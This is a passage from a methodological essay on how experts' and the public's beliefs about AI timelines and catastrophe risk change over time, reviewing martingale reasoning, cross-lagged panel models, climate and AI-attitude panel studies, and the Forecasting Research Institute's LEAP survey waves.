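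For example, in a report on AI risk he had put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability of the relevant advanced systems by then at 65%. These figures implied that if he saw such systems being built, he would put the probability of catastrophe at only about 8%. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. He thinks part of the problem is that people accept a prediction intellectually but don't feel that it's real until they see it come true.

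Carlsmith stresses that even a perfect reasoner can predict the direction in which her beliefs will probably change. In his example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, so she should now say 42%. She has an 80% chance of becoming more worried, by 8 points, and a 20% chance of becoming less worried, by 32 points, so her expected change is zero.

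This also means that a good reasoner should never give more than a 1/x chance that her probability will ever grow x-fold. Someone who now puts the risk at 1% should see at most a 50% chance that she will ever put it at 2%, and at most a 10% chance that she will ever put it at 10%.

Even a sceptic may reasonably expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of dying is 8%. After a mile, they will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely they will see no sign, and their estimate will rise to 10%, though they will probably survive. Similarly, someone who expects human-level AI but thinks it will probably turn out fine could become a little more worried at each wave as its arrival becomes more certain. Rising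 worry in a panel is therefore a sign of bad reasoning only if it rises by more than people's earlier answers allow.

Repeated swings are harder to justify. A reader of the essay calculated that someone who says 20% should give at most a 2/3 chance of later saying 30%, and someone who says 30% should give at most a 7/8 chance of returning to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips should therefore be at most about half a percent.

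But Carlsmith doubts that people have well-formed expectations about their future estimates. He relays AI researcher Katja Grace's suggestion that people may hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answers depend on which considerations occur to them that day. Someone who discovers that an old estimate was badly wrong should also correct it, even if that makes her earlier self look irrational.

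People also change their minds by thinking, without any news. The martingale argument assumes that a forecaster has already worked out what her beliefs imply, but real people may take months to see that a shorter timeline should make them more worried. A positive γ could reflect this delay. It would show that respondents weren't ideal reasoners, but if the analyst had ruled out noise and news, it would still be evidence that one belief had led to the other. One way to check is to ask people in advance how they would respond to particular events. *Some of my predictable updates on AI* does this informally, listing predictions for the next year or so and how its author thought he should update if they turned out wrong.

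### Dates, rounding and log-odds

Whether answers form a martingale also depends on the quantity being forecast. Many AI surveys ask for the year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and this median year generally isn't a martingale. Suppose someone gives 60% to arrival in 2030 and 40% to arrival in 2050, so her median is 2030. If she will soon learn which year is right, her median has a 60% chance of staying at 2030 and a 40% chance of moving to 2050. Its expected value is 2038, eight years later than her current answer. The probability of arrival by a fixed date doesn't have this problem.

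Many respondents give a very low probability of catastrophe, which has far more room to rise than to fall. If someone at 1% has a 5% chance of soon moving to 10%, she must otherwise drop to about 0.5% for her expected forecast to stay at 1%. If she rounds to whole percentages, she will still report 1% after that drop, so her average reported answer will rise to 1.45% only because of rounding.

Rounding can also make an immediate update look delayed. If the probability of early arrival rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and then to 0.6, the consistent reasoner's probability of catastrophe rises from 13.2% to 16% and then to 18.8%. Rounded to the nearest 5%, her answers are 15%, 15% and 20%, so her timeline appears to change one wave before her probability of catastrophe does. Augenblick and Rabin's simulations suggest that rounding to the nearest 5% has little effect on their test, but the simulated beliefs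 started at 50%, where a 5-point step matters much less than at 3%.

Analysts often convert probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), to spread out the low values. On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as a move from 33% to 50%. Log-odds also have no floor or ceiling, which suits models that assume continuous, unbounded answers. But answers of exactly 0% have no log-odds, so analysts must replace them with a small positive probability.

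If a person's probabilities form a martingale, their log-odds generally do not, because the conversion from probability to log-odds is nonlinear. Suppose someone at 10% has an equal chance of moving to 1% or to 19%. Her expected probability stays at 10%, but her log-odds start at −2.20 and move to −4.60 or −1.45, which average −3.02. *Divisible Updating*, a theoretical paper, makes the related point that if people's beliefs are a fixed transformation of a Bayesian's, their beliefs do not form a martingale even though the Bayesian's do.

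This drift can create a cross-lagged effect. People who expect AI soon probably also expect to learn more about the danger before the next wave. If their probability of catastrophe is below 50%, their log-odds should fall further on average than those of people who expect AI late and expect to learn little. γ would then be negative even if everyone reasoned perfectly. An analyst who tests for a martingale should therefore use the raw probabilities, and should expect some predictable change if a cross-lagged model uses log-odds.

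## What have panel studies of public views on AI and climate change found?

Public surveys usually ask how far people agree with a statement, so analysts can't check whether the answers form a martingale. They can still test whether one belief tends to follow another. Climate researchers have debated a case similar to that of AI timelines and fear of catastrophe.

People who think climate scientists agree with one another are more likely to believe that humans are causing climate change. They may be deferring to the scientists. But people who already believe humans are causing it may assume that scientists do too, and political outlook may shape both beliefs.

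The gateway belief model gives the most weight to deference to scientists. According to *The Gateway Belief Model (GBM)* (van der Linden, 2021), people who learn how much scientists agree become more likely to believe that climate change is real and human-caused, and they worry about it more. These changes then make them more willing to support action.

### Does perceived agreement come first?

In 2018 Kerr and Wilson tested the first step of this theory on 356 psychology undergraduates in New Zealand, who answered the same questions twice, five months apart. Their cross-lagged model did not remove stable differences between students from the estimates. They concluded that beliefs about the consensus "do not have a strong influence on personal beliefs over time".

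Kerr's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Why do we argue about science*, went further, using longitudinal data apparently from the same students. The analysis suggested that people's own beliefs may skew their perceptions of scientific agreement, the reverse of the gateway account. But an experiment in the thesis suggested that people do base their beliefs on what they think scientists think, and Kerr accepted that the two results somewhat conflict.

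Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, who defend the gateway model, replied within months in a letter, *Perceptions of scientific consensus predict later beliefs* (2018). They objected that the students' average answers had hardly moved. Perceived consensus went from 78.0% to 78.7%, and belief in climate change from 5.16 to 5.18, so they asked what change Kerr and Wilson could have been measuring. This objection is weak, because some students' answers could have risen while others' fell, leaving the average flat. Their objection to the sample is better, because most of these students already accepted climate change, which left little variation for either belief to explain.

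They then analysed their own panel, a nationally representative sample of 1,263 Americans surveyed in March 2015, 905 of whom answered again in September. Respondents estimated what proportion of climate scientists think humans are the main cause of global warming, and chose one of four statements about global warming, from "isn't happening" to "caused mostly by human activities". Perceived consensus in March predicted climate belief in September (0.24) somewhat more strongly than climate belief in March predicted perceived consensus in September (0.16), but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Perceived consensus predicted later climate belief among both liberals (0.35) and conservatives (0.18).

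So two similar studies reached opposite conclusions, and the American one has the same weakness as the New Zealand one. Its model could show effects even if nobody's outlook changed between March and September and neither belief affected the other. The two answers correlated at 0.37 in March. If they also correlated at 0.37 across the two surveys, and if answers correlated from one survey to the next at 0.44 for climate belief and 0.63 for consensus, the model would give an effect of 0.24 for perceived consensus on climate belief and 0.16 for the reverse. A correlation of 0.44 is low, but the belief question had only four possible answers. Perceived consensus might then look more influential than climate belief only because people answered the consensus question more consistently.

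The model also fitted rather badly (χ² = 17.85), which suggests that something is missing. Its fit could be tested because, unlike an ordinary two-wave CLPM, it had a spare degree of freedom. The most likely reason for the poor fit is that the model left out the correlation between the September residuals. If so, the two beliefs were more closely correlated in September than the March answers could explain. News, quick inference and steady outlooks would all have that effect. Van der Linden and colleagues wondered whether a "common method factor" linked the answers, meaning that the way people respond to such questions made the answers correlate.

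They put more weight on experiments that randomly assign people to read a message about the scientific consensus. In the largest, with about 6,300 Americans, the message raised perceived consensus by 0.88 standard deviations. Climate belief and worry rose too, but support for public action rose by only 0.09. Van der Linden expects this, because only part of the change carries over at each step in the chain.

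The experiments show that the message changes people's beliefs, but how it does so is less certain. A typical message reads "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening". Readers learn what scientists think, but they also read a confident statement about the climate. This is the fat-handedness that Rohrer and Murayama warned about.

The effect of such messages also fades. Van der Linden cites one study in which about half the effect was gone within a week and another in which none remained after several months. Kerr and Wilson could therefore have found little effect over five months even if people do infer their climate beliefs from what scientists think. An AI panel with waves six months apart might also miss the effect of an alarming forecast that worried people for two weeks.

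### A climate panel with random intercepts

*Ideological underpinnings of climate change beliefs* (Milfont, Sibley and Osborne, 2025) provides a better test, though of a different pair of beliefs, because its panel is much larger. It used 14 annual waves of the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study, from 2009 to 2022. Of the 72,910 people who took part at least once, just over half did so three times or more.

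Milfont and colleagues studied two ideological attitudes. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others, and right-wing authoritarianism combines submission to authority with attachment to convention. They measured climate beliefs by averaging people's agreement with "Climate change is real" and "Climate change is caused by humans" on a scale from 1 to 7. They fitted the RI-CLPM separately for men and women and held the lagged effects equal from year to year.

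People who scored high on either ideological attitude throughout the study tended to have weaker climate beliefs throughout. The lagged effects were much less impressive:

| Effect, one year later | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Social dominance on climate beliefs | −0.047 | −0.057 |
| Climate beliefs on social dominance | −0.032 | −0.028 |
| Authoritarianism on climate beliefs | 0.008 (not significant) | −0.017 |
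| Climate beliefs on authoritarianism | 0.007 | 0.001 (not significant) |

If a woman's social dominance score was one point above her usual level, her climate beliefs a year later would on average be about 0.047 points below their usual level. The sample was so large that even an effect of 0.007 was statistically significant. With a hundredth as many people, the 95% confidence interval around −0.047 would run from roughly −0.15 to +0.05, too wide to tell whether there was an effect.

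Milfont and colleagues conclude that social dominance influences climate beliefs more than the reverse, but I doubt that the data support this. The estimates are in raw scale points, and women's climate answers vary about 1.5 times as much as their social dominance answers. In standard deviations, the effect of social dominance on climate beliefs is about −0.03 and the reverse effect is about −0.05, so the reverse effect is larger. This conversion is rough because it uses the spread of people's answers rather than the spread of their departures from their usual levels. The safest conclusion seems to be that both effects are tiny.

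Results from earlier studies without random intercepts also differed on the direction of the effect. Milfont and colleagues describe a study of 674 New Zealand students in which climate denial predicted higher social dominance five months later, but social dominance did not predict later denial. *The influence of social dominance orientation and right-wing authoritarianism on environmentalism* (Stanley, Milfont and colleagues, 2019) used the national panel with a five-year gap and found effects in both directions. Willingness to make sacrifices for the environment predicted later social dominance more strongly than social dominance predicted later willingness.

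In the New Zealand data, about a third of a departure from someone's usual climate belief (0.32 for women and 0.33 for men) carried over to the next year. Some of the rest was probably noise in the answers, but participants do seem to return to their usual levels, whereas an ideal forecaster's changes of mind would last. Average climate belief also rose from 5.2 to 6.0 among women and from 4.9 to 5.6 among men, although new recruits may account for part of this. The lagged effects leave out shared shifts like these, so they don't explain the largest change in climate beliefs in the data.

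Ideology is a lasting outlook that could shape many beliefs, so the link between people's usual levels seems to reflect a shared disposition. But Milfont and colleagues averaged the two climate questions because the answers correlated at 0.54, so the study can't show whether ideology explains why the two beliefs go together. A researcher on AI risk beliefs would want to explain that kind of correlation.

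*Longitudinal relations between belief in climate change and environmental efficacy* uses two waves of the same national study, a year apart, with 13,918 people. It reports partial support for the idea that believing climate change is real and believing in the value of personal action strengthen each other. A stable outlook that shapes both beliefs could produce the same result. In a sample that large, a cross-lagged effect of only about 0.02 would be statistically significant.

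### Trust in AI at work

Panel studies of AI have mostly measured trust and general attitudes. Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, surveyed American employees from various industries in three waves. They distinguished calculative trust, based on weighing costs and benefits, from cognitive trust, based on judging a system competent, and affective trust, based on feeling.

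In the cross-lagged panel model, calculative trust led to cognitive trust, which led to affective trust. Affective trust also led back to cognitive trust, and cognitive trust to calculative trust. The researchers interpreted this as trust developing in stages. Of the three forms, only calculative trust predicted critical thinking about AI.

The paper doesn't describe the model as having random intercepts, so the estimates probably still include stable differences between employees. A general inclination to trust technology could then account for effects in both directions. Employees may well still go through the stages, first finding an AI tool useful and then coming to rely on it. With three waves, an analyst could fit an RI-CLPM to the same answers and see how many of the effects remained.

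An earlier three-wave survey by an overlapping team is more directly about worry. In *Examining the Diffusion of Innovations from a Dynamic, Differential-Effects Perspective*, Xu, Kee and colleagues (2024) found that employees who feared for their job security developed increasingly negative attitudes toward adopting AI. This fear had more influence on people who already disliked the idea of adopting it. Being able to try AI out improved attitudes only among people who already liked the idea.

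This hints that people with different starting attitudes respond differently to the same experience, as Gus and Hana did in the earlier example.

### Attitudes in Finland and the Netherlands

*Self-determination and attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Bergdahl, Latikka and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,226 Finnish adults in May and June 2021 and 828 of them again a year later. It measured positive and negative attitudes with 20 statements, such as "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous". The analysis separated stable differences between people from change over time, but it did not include lagged effects.

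They also asked about three psychological needs in relation to new technologies. Autonomy meant feeling able to influence how one uses them, competence meant feeling good at using them, and relatedness meant finding that they help one connect with others. The table shows how much higher or lower attitudes were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when each need was one standard deviation higher:

| | Positive attitudes: within-person | Positive attitudes: between-person | Negative attitudes: within-person | Negative attitudes: between-person |
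|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.13 | −0.29 |
| Competence | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.12 | 0.07 (not significant) | −0.16 |
| Relatedness | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.13 | −0.20 |

People who felt more competent with technology were also more positive about AI. But when someone's sense of competence rose between the two surveys, their attitude toward AI didn't reliably change. The panel therefore gives little support to the idea that training people to use technology makes them like AI more, although a single survey would have suggested it.

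Autonomy and relatedness changed together with attitudes toward AI within the same person. The data can't establish Bergdahl and colleagues' claim that increases in autonomy and relatedness led to more positive attitudes, because the model compares changes over the same year. Someone who becomes keener on AI may start to feel more in control of it, or a good mood on the day of the survey may raise every answer. Both surveys also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when few respondents could have talked to a capable AI system.

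Attitudes barely changed on average that year, and they varied far more between people than within the same person. For positive attitudes, the standard deviation was 1.15 across respondents at each wave and 0.43 within respondents.

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) looked directly for the effect of news in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, which followed a Dutch sample through several waves in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. They expected people to see ChatGPT's influence on society as larger and more harmful over time, and the news to drive this. They collected 2,056 articles that Dutch news outlets published between January and October, and used a language model to classify each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. The classifications agreed fairly well with a human coder's on 100 test sentences. The researchers then linked the articles to what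 respondents said about their news exposure.

The public quickly became aware of ChatGPT, but neither news coverage nor survey responses showed clear signs of panic. News exposure did not influence how people saw ChatGPT's effect on society. A null result is less likely than a positive one to be an artefact of stable differences between people, although such differences can also hide an effect, as in Cao's example.

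The method may be more useful to AI risk researchers than the result, because it could help them adjust for news exposure. Linking people to the articles in their own newspapers measures exposure without relying entirely on their memory, though it doesn't record what they thought of the articles. Nine or ten months of reporting on a chatbot is also a milder test than a serious accident would be.

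Neither the Finnish nor the American trust study estimated lagged effects while clearly separating out stable differences between people, but this is feasible with public samples. *Does developing a belief in one conspiracy theory* (2025) used the RI-CLPM to test whether coming to believe one conspiracy theory makes people more likely to believe others, a question similar in form to the one about AI risk beliefs. Its larger study had 978 participants and 13 monthly waves.

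### From trust in tools to fear of catastrophe

Together, the climate and AI panels make it more likely that lasting outlooks explain much of the correlation among AI risk beliefs. In New Zealand, differences between people in ideology were clearly linked to differences in climate belief, but changes in one hardly predicted changes in the other a year later. In Finland, people differed from one another much more than they changed over time. But annual surveys can easily miss quick inferences, and the consensus experiments show that people do change a belief when they learn something relevant to it. The weak lagged effects are therefore stronger evidence against slow inference from one belief to another than against inference in general.

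These panels provide less evidence about forecasts of catastrophe, because none of them measured people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe or the date of human-level AI. The Finnish scale combines one statement about danger with seven other complaints, so a person's score could rise because they had become more annoyed by AI but no more afraid of it. Xu and colleagues measured fear of losing a job, which a person can have while thinking that human extinction from AI is absurd.

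People adjust their trust in everyday tools through experience. If an AI assistant keeps booking the wrong flights, its user will trust it less within days, and she will notice if it improves. Nobody gets such feedback about catastrophe, so changes in beliefs about it depend more on arguments, news and whom people trust. A person's lasting outlook may therefore influence these beliefs more than it influences trust in everyday tools.

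Trust and fear can also rise together. Suppose an accountant finds that an AI system now does in an hour what used to take her a week. She trusts it more, and she may also conclude that human-level AI is close and that people will struggle to control it. A panel survey of attitudes would then show her becoming more positive about AI, even if a survey of risk beliefs showed her becoming more worried. A researcher who used distrust of AI tools to measure fear of catastrophe would wrongly conclude that her fear had fallen.

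Attitudes and forecasts should also change in different ways. A respondent can reasonably expect to like a new tool more once she is used to it, so a predictable drift in her trust, unlike an expected rise in her probability of catastrophe, is not a sign of bad reasoning.

Members of the public may also change their views on catastrophe more easily than experts do, as newcomers to the subject did at the Harvard event where Kestin and Soares polled the audience. A public panel might therefore show more change, but much of it could be first reactions that fade, as the effect of the consensus messages did.

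Standing panels such as the Pew Research Center's, which survey the same people for years, could track these changes if they repeated questions about timing and catastrophe. Asking only about general concern over AI would not be enough, because concern could mean fear of unemployment or of extinction. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys members of the public as well as experts, asks for forecasts.

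## What can the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel support so far?

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month since June 2025, and plans to continue for at least three years. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is probably the best source for studying how AI risk beliefs change within people. But the institute seems to have repeated only one question so far, and it is about neither timing nor catastrophe, so researchers can't yet use LEAP to fit a cross-lagged model of beliefs about timing and catastrophe.

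### Who is on the panel

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult about AI. They invited authors of highly cited or top-rated AI papers, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and let invitees recommend others. By the end of the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

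The panel also has 60 of the 67 superforecasters invited and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had already put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies, so they are probably more diligent than the average American, even though Murphy and colleagues weight their answers to match the US population.

Of the about 4,000 people on the recruitment lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. About 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with using resources to improve the world, compared with 14% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

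Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to overrepresented groups, and their main results hardly changed, which is reassuring about averages. A correlation between two beliefs can be more sensitive to who is on the panel. Suppose people with ties to Effective Altruism scored one standard deviation higher than everyone else on both short timelines and fear of catastrophe, and the two beliefs were unrelated within each group. The beliefs would then correlate at 0.11 if 14% of panel members had such ties, and at 0.17 if 28% did. Analysts should therefore apply the weights to the correlations too, or fit the model to the two groups separately.

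### Payment, scoring and feedback

Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute gives prizes for the best explanations.

The panel also offers prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules, under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. One such rule, the Brier score, sets the penalty as the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 30% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 30% and 0.25 if she says 50%.

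The panel's accuracy prizes can't reward a careful answer about a catastrophe by 2100, because the panel will end long before anyone can score that answer. Panelists may carry over good habits from questions that resolve sooner, but the prizes give them little reason to think hard about whether to write 2% or 6%.

Panelists can also compare their forecasts with everyone else's when the institute publishes results. This may improve their forecasts, but it makes it harder to study why beliefs change. For example, a panelist might expect human-level AI in 2032 and put the probability of catastrophe at 30%. After seeing that most panelists give later dates and lower probabilities, she might move to 2036 and 20%. Another panelist, who started with a later date and a lower probability than most, might move the other way on both. Their changes would look as if later dates made people less worried,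 but the published results would be a time-varying confounder, because each person had only moved towards the group.

### How many people have stayed

The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% from Wave 1 to Wave 2 and by 4% from Wave 2 to Wave 3. The second drop was largest among policy researchers (7.2%) and smallest among economists (1.7%).

The 23% fall is hard to reconcile with the 277 expert respondents reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's web report *Wave 2* (2025). If 277 experts remained after a 23% fall, about 360 would have completed Wave 1, but only 339 completed any of the first three waves. The two counts probably differ in whom they include. For example, the web report may count people who answered only some of the questions.

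These falls in completions also don't show how many individuals dropped out. If 10% of Wave 2 respondents skipped Wave 3, and a group equal to 6% of Wave 2 respondents returned after missing Wave 2, completions would fall by only 4%. An analyst fitting an RI-CLPM would want to know how many people answered each combination of waves.

Wave 8 gives better evidence. Of the experts and superforecasters who completed Wave 1, 264 also completed Wave 8. At most 399 people in those two groups (339 + 60) could have completed Wave 1, so at least 66% of those who did were still taking part nine months later. Zhang and colleagues could match only 49 of 352 researchers after three years. The payments probably helped, but panelists who expect another survey next month may also be easier to keep than people who hear nothing for three years.

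The institute could also compare the Wave 1 answers of the people who left with those of the people who stayed. If the people with the most extreme forecasts had left, the matched respondents would look steadier than the original panel.

### The one repeated question

Most waves consist of new questions. Wave 2, for example, was about AI in science and medicine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which presents Wave 4, covers AI research, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and infrastructure construction. This gives policymakers forecasts on many subjects but little evidence of how anyone's forecasts change.

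Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat a question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists again forecast how AI's impact on society by 2040 would rank on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer and forecaster Nate Silver devised to compare technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium"). Level 10 is for something as important as the rise of humans.

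Each panelist divided 100% among the levels, so we can calculate the level they expected on average. Someone who gives 50% to level 7 and 50% to level 8 has an expected level of 7.5. These are the averages for people who answered both times:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

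A rise of 0.20 would result if every expert moved 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" in Wave 1 to "technology of the century" in Wave 8.

Because the panel follows the same people, the rises can't come from a change in who took part, and we can see how individual forecasts changed. About 74% of people ended within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If the changes followed a bell curve, these shares would imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, more than four times the experts' average rise. The average therefore understates how much individual forecasts changed.

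Two waves can't show how much of this movement was real. A panelist who found the scale confusing could answer 7.5 one summer and 8.5 the next spring without learning anything in between. With a third wave, an analyst could see whether people kept their new forecasts or went back to their old ones. The rise among superforecasters isn't evidence of bad reasoning, because everyone in the panel lived through the same nine months of AI news.

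Superforecasters also moved closer to experts, and the gap shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters may have responded more strongly to the same news because they started out more sceptical, or they may have moved towards the experts after the institute published the Wave 1 results in November 2025. The averages fit both explanations.

The question is also a poor measure of fear, because a technology can be as important as electricity by curing diseases or by causing disasters. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. The question doesn't separate timing from scale, since someone could give AI a low rank because they expect its major effects after 2040 or because they expect it never to matter much.

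Wave 8 also shows how news can arrive during a wave. Panelists forecast the longest software task that AI systems would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, with length measured as the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before it closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Only panelists who answered on or after that date could have known this, so an analyst could adjust for the news by using the date of each answer.

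### Asking for the inference directly

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). They gave forecasts for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute later reported the forecasts that assumed neither scenario in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

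| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

With these questions, the institute asks panelists directly about the inference that cross-lagged models are meant to detect. A panelist who says 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress shows how much her view of the danger depends on the speed of progress. Researchers don't have to wait for her to change her mind, and because she gives both answers on the same day, her stable outlook can't be mistaken for an effect of one belief on the other.

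In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, since some expected earlier accidents to lead governments to impose protections.

Conditional forecasts also let us ask how much of the disagreement about catastrophe comes from disagreement about the speed of AI progress. In this invented example, each person's overall forecast is the average of their two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think rapid and slow progress are. For simplicity, any progress that isn't rapid counts as slow.

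| | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe if slow | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | 60% | 10% | 2% | 6.8% |
| June | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Kofi | 10% | 40% | 20% | 22% |

Ivan is more worried about catastrophe than June is only because he expects faster progress. Kofi agrees with June about the speed of progress but is far more worried for other reasons. A survey that collected only their overall risk estimates couldn't distinguish the two disagreements.

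The median answers suggest that different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only some of the disagreement about risk. Someone who accepted those answers would put the risk at no more than 10% by 2100, even if she were certain of rapid progress. The institute mentions that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Expecting faster progress would not be enough to move someone from the median expert's view to his.

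An analyst with individual answers could go further by linking two waves. In Wave 8, panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 2050. If early dates and fear are correlated only because people infer danger from speed, panelists with early and late dates should give about the same catastrophe forecasts *within each scenario*. If those who expect AGI early give higher forecasts even when everyone assumes rapid progress, something else also connects the beliefs, such as a shared disposition or reading that convinced them of both. This comparison needs no lagged model and no further waves, so it may be the most useful thing LEAP can offer today.

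### What conditional forecasts leave open

A conditional forecast is about a hypothetical world, and people may respond differently when the world actually changes. Carlsmith, for example, expected real progress to frighten him far more than his own figures implied. If the institute repeated the conditional questions and each time also asked how likely rapid progress was, an analyst could check whether people's overall forecasts moved as their conditional forecasts implied, as the consistent reasoner's did in the earlier example.

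The answers also don't show that panelists think speed itself causes the danger. A panelist who imagines rapid progress may also imagine companies cutting corners and governments failing to regulate them. Her forecast of 10% might then mostly reflect reckless companies, and she might worry much less about equally fast progress under strict rules.

Conditional forecasts also cannot tell us which belief came first. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and catastrophe a 10% chance if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. Her overall probability of catastrophe is 4%. By Bayes' rule, if she learned that a catastrophe was going to happen, she should raise her probability of rapid progress to 2.5 / 4, or about 63%. Her answers therefore connect the beliefs in both directions, whichever one she formed first.

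The published figures are also mostly separate medians for each question. The median rises fivefold between the slow and rapid scenarios for both 2050 and 2100, but a typical panelist's own estimates may not have risen fivefold. The institute calculated one figure person by person, dividing each panelist's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was about 30% under slow progress and 67% under rapid progress. A similar calculation of how much each panelist's estimate of AI risk rises with the speed of progress would be more useful here.

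Wave 10 used the same kind of question to ask about benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecasts a US life expectancy of 95 years in 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. So experts as a group seem to expect faster progress to bring both more benefit and more harm, which we wouldn't predict if general pessimism alone linked speed and danger. Individual answers would show whether the people who see the most danger in rapid progress also see the most benefit.

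The public was more pessimistic than experts about AI in general but thought a specific disaster was less likely, which is another reason not to use attitudes as a measure of risk forecasts. In Wave 9, members of the public gave a 35% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, while experts gave 62%. Only 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the US to be positive, a smaller share than among experts.

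### The "rapid progress" question

In Wave 1, panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress, at the end of 2030, as the best description of the state of AI. It would be a mistake to use these predictions as the chance of rapid progress in a table like the one for Ivan, June and Kofi. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

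Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that panelists had forecast a share of votes, not a probability. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording in its report and launch post. The revised version says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress.

The share of panelists a person expects to call progress rapid can be very different from that person's own probability of rapid progress. Mara is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid anyway. Nils thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. He expects 70% of panelists to call it rapid if it happens and 3% if it doesn't, so his forecast is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.03, which is also about 23%.

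The institute asks in this way because nobody publishes an official record of whether AI progress was rapid, and a vote of the panel gives it something to score forecasts against. But this complicates a study of belief change, because a panelist's answer could shift when she changes her mind about her colleagues rather than about AI.

The AGI question in Wave 8 also relies on the panel's judgement, but panelists give the probability of a single event, that more than half of panelists will agree that AGI exists. The definition of AGI is fairly specific. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A panelist could still give a late date because she expects other panelists to be slow to admit that AGI has arrived.

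Good Judgment, the company through which the institute recruited its superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that another summary, the institute's blog post on Wave 5, left out nuance that was in the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in how people see superforecasters, so this is weaker evidence than a correction by the institute itself. Still, anyone analysing LEAP should work from the full questions, not the summaries.

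### Which beliefs have how many waves

Among the published results, these are the pairs of beliefs closest to the ones that interest us:

| Pair of beliefs | Waves that asked about both | When the institute asked about each |
|---|---|---|
| Date of AGI and AI catastrophe | 0 | Date in Wave 8, catastrophe in Wave 9 |
| AI's impact by 2040 and AI catastrophe | 0 | Impact in Waves 1 and 8, catastrophe in Wave 9 |
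| AI's impact by 2040 and date of AGI | 1 | Impact in Waves 1 and 8, date in Wave 8 |
| AI's impact by 2040 and panelists' view of progress in 2030 | 1 | Impact in Waves 1 and 8, view of progress in Wave 1 |

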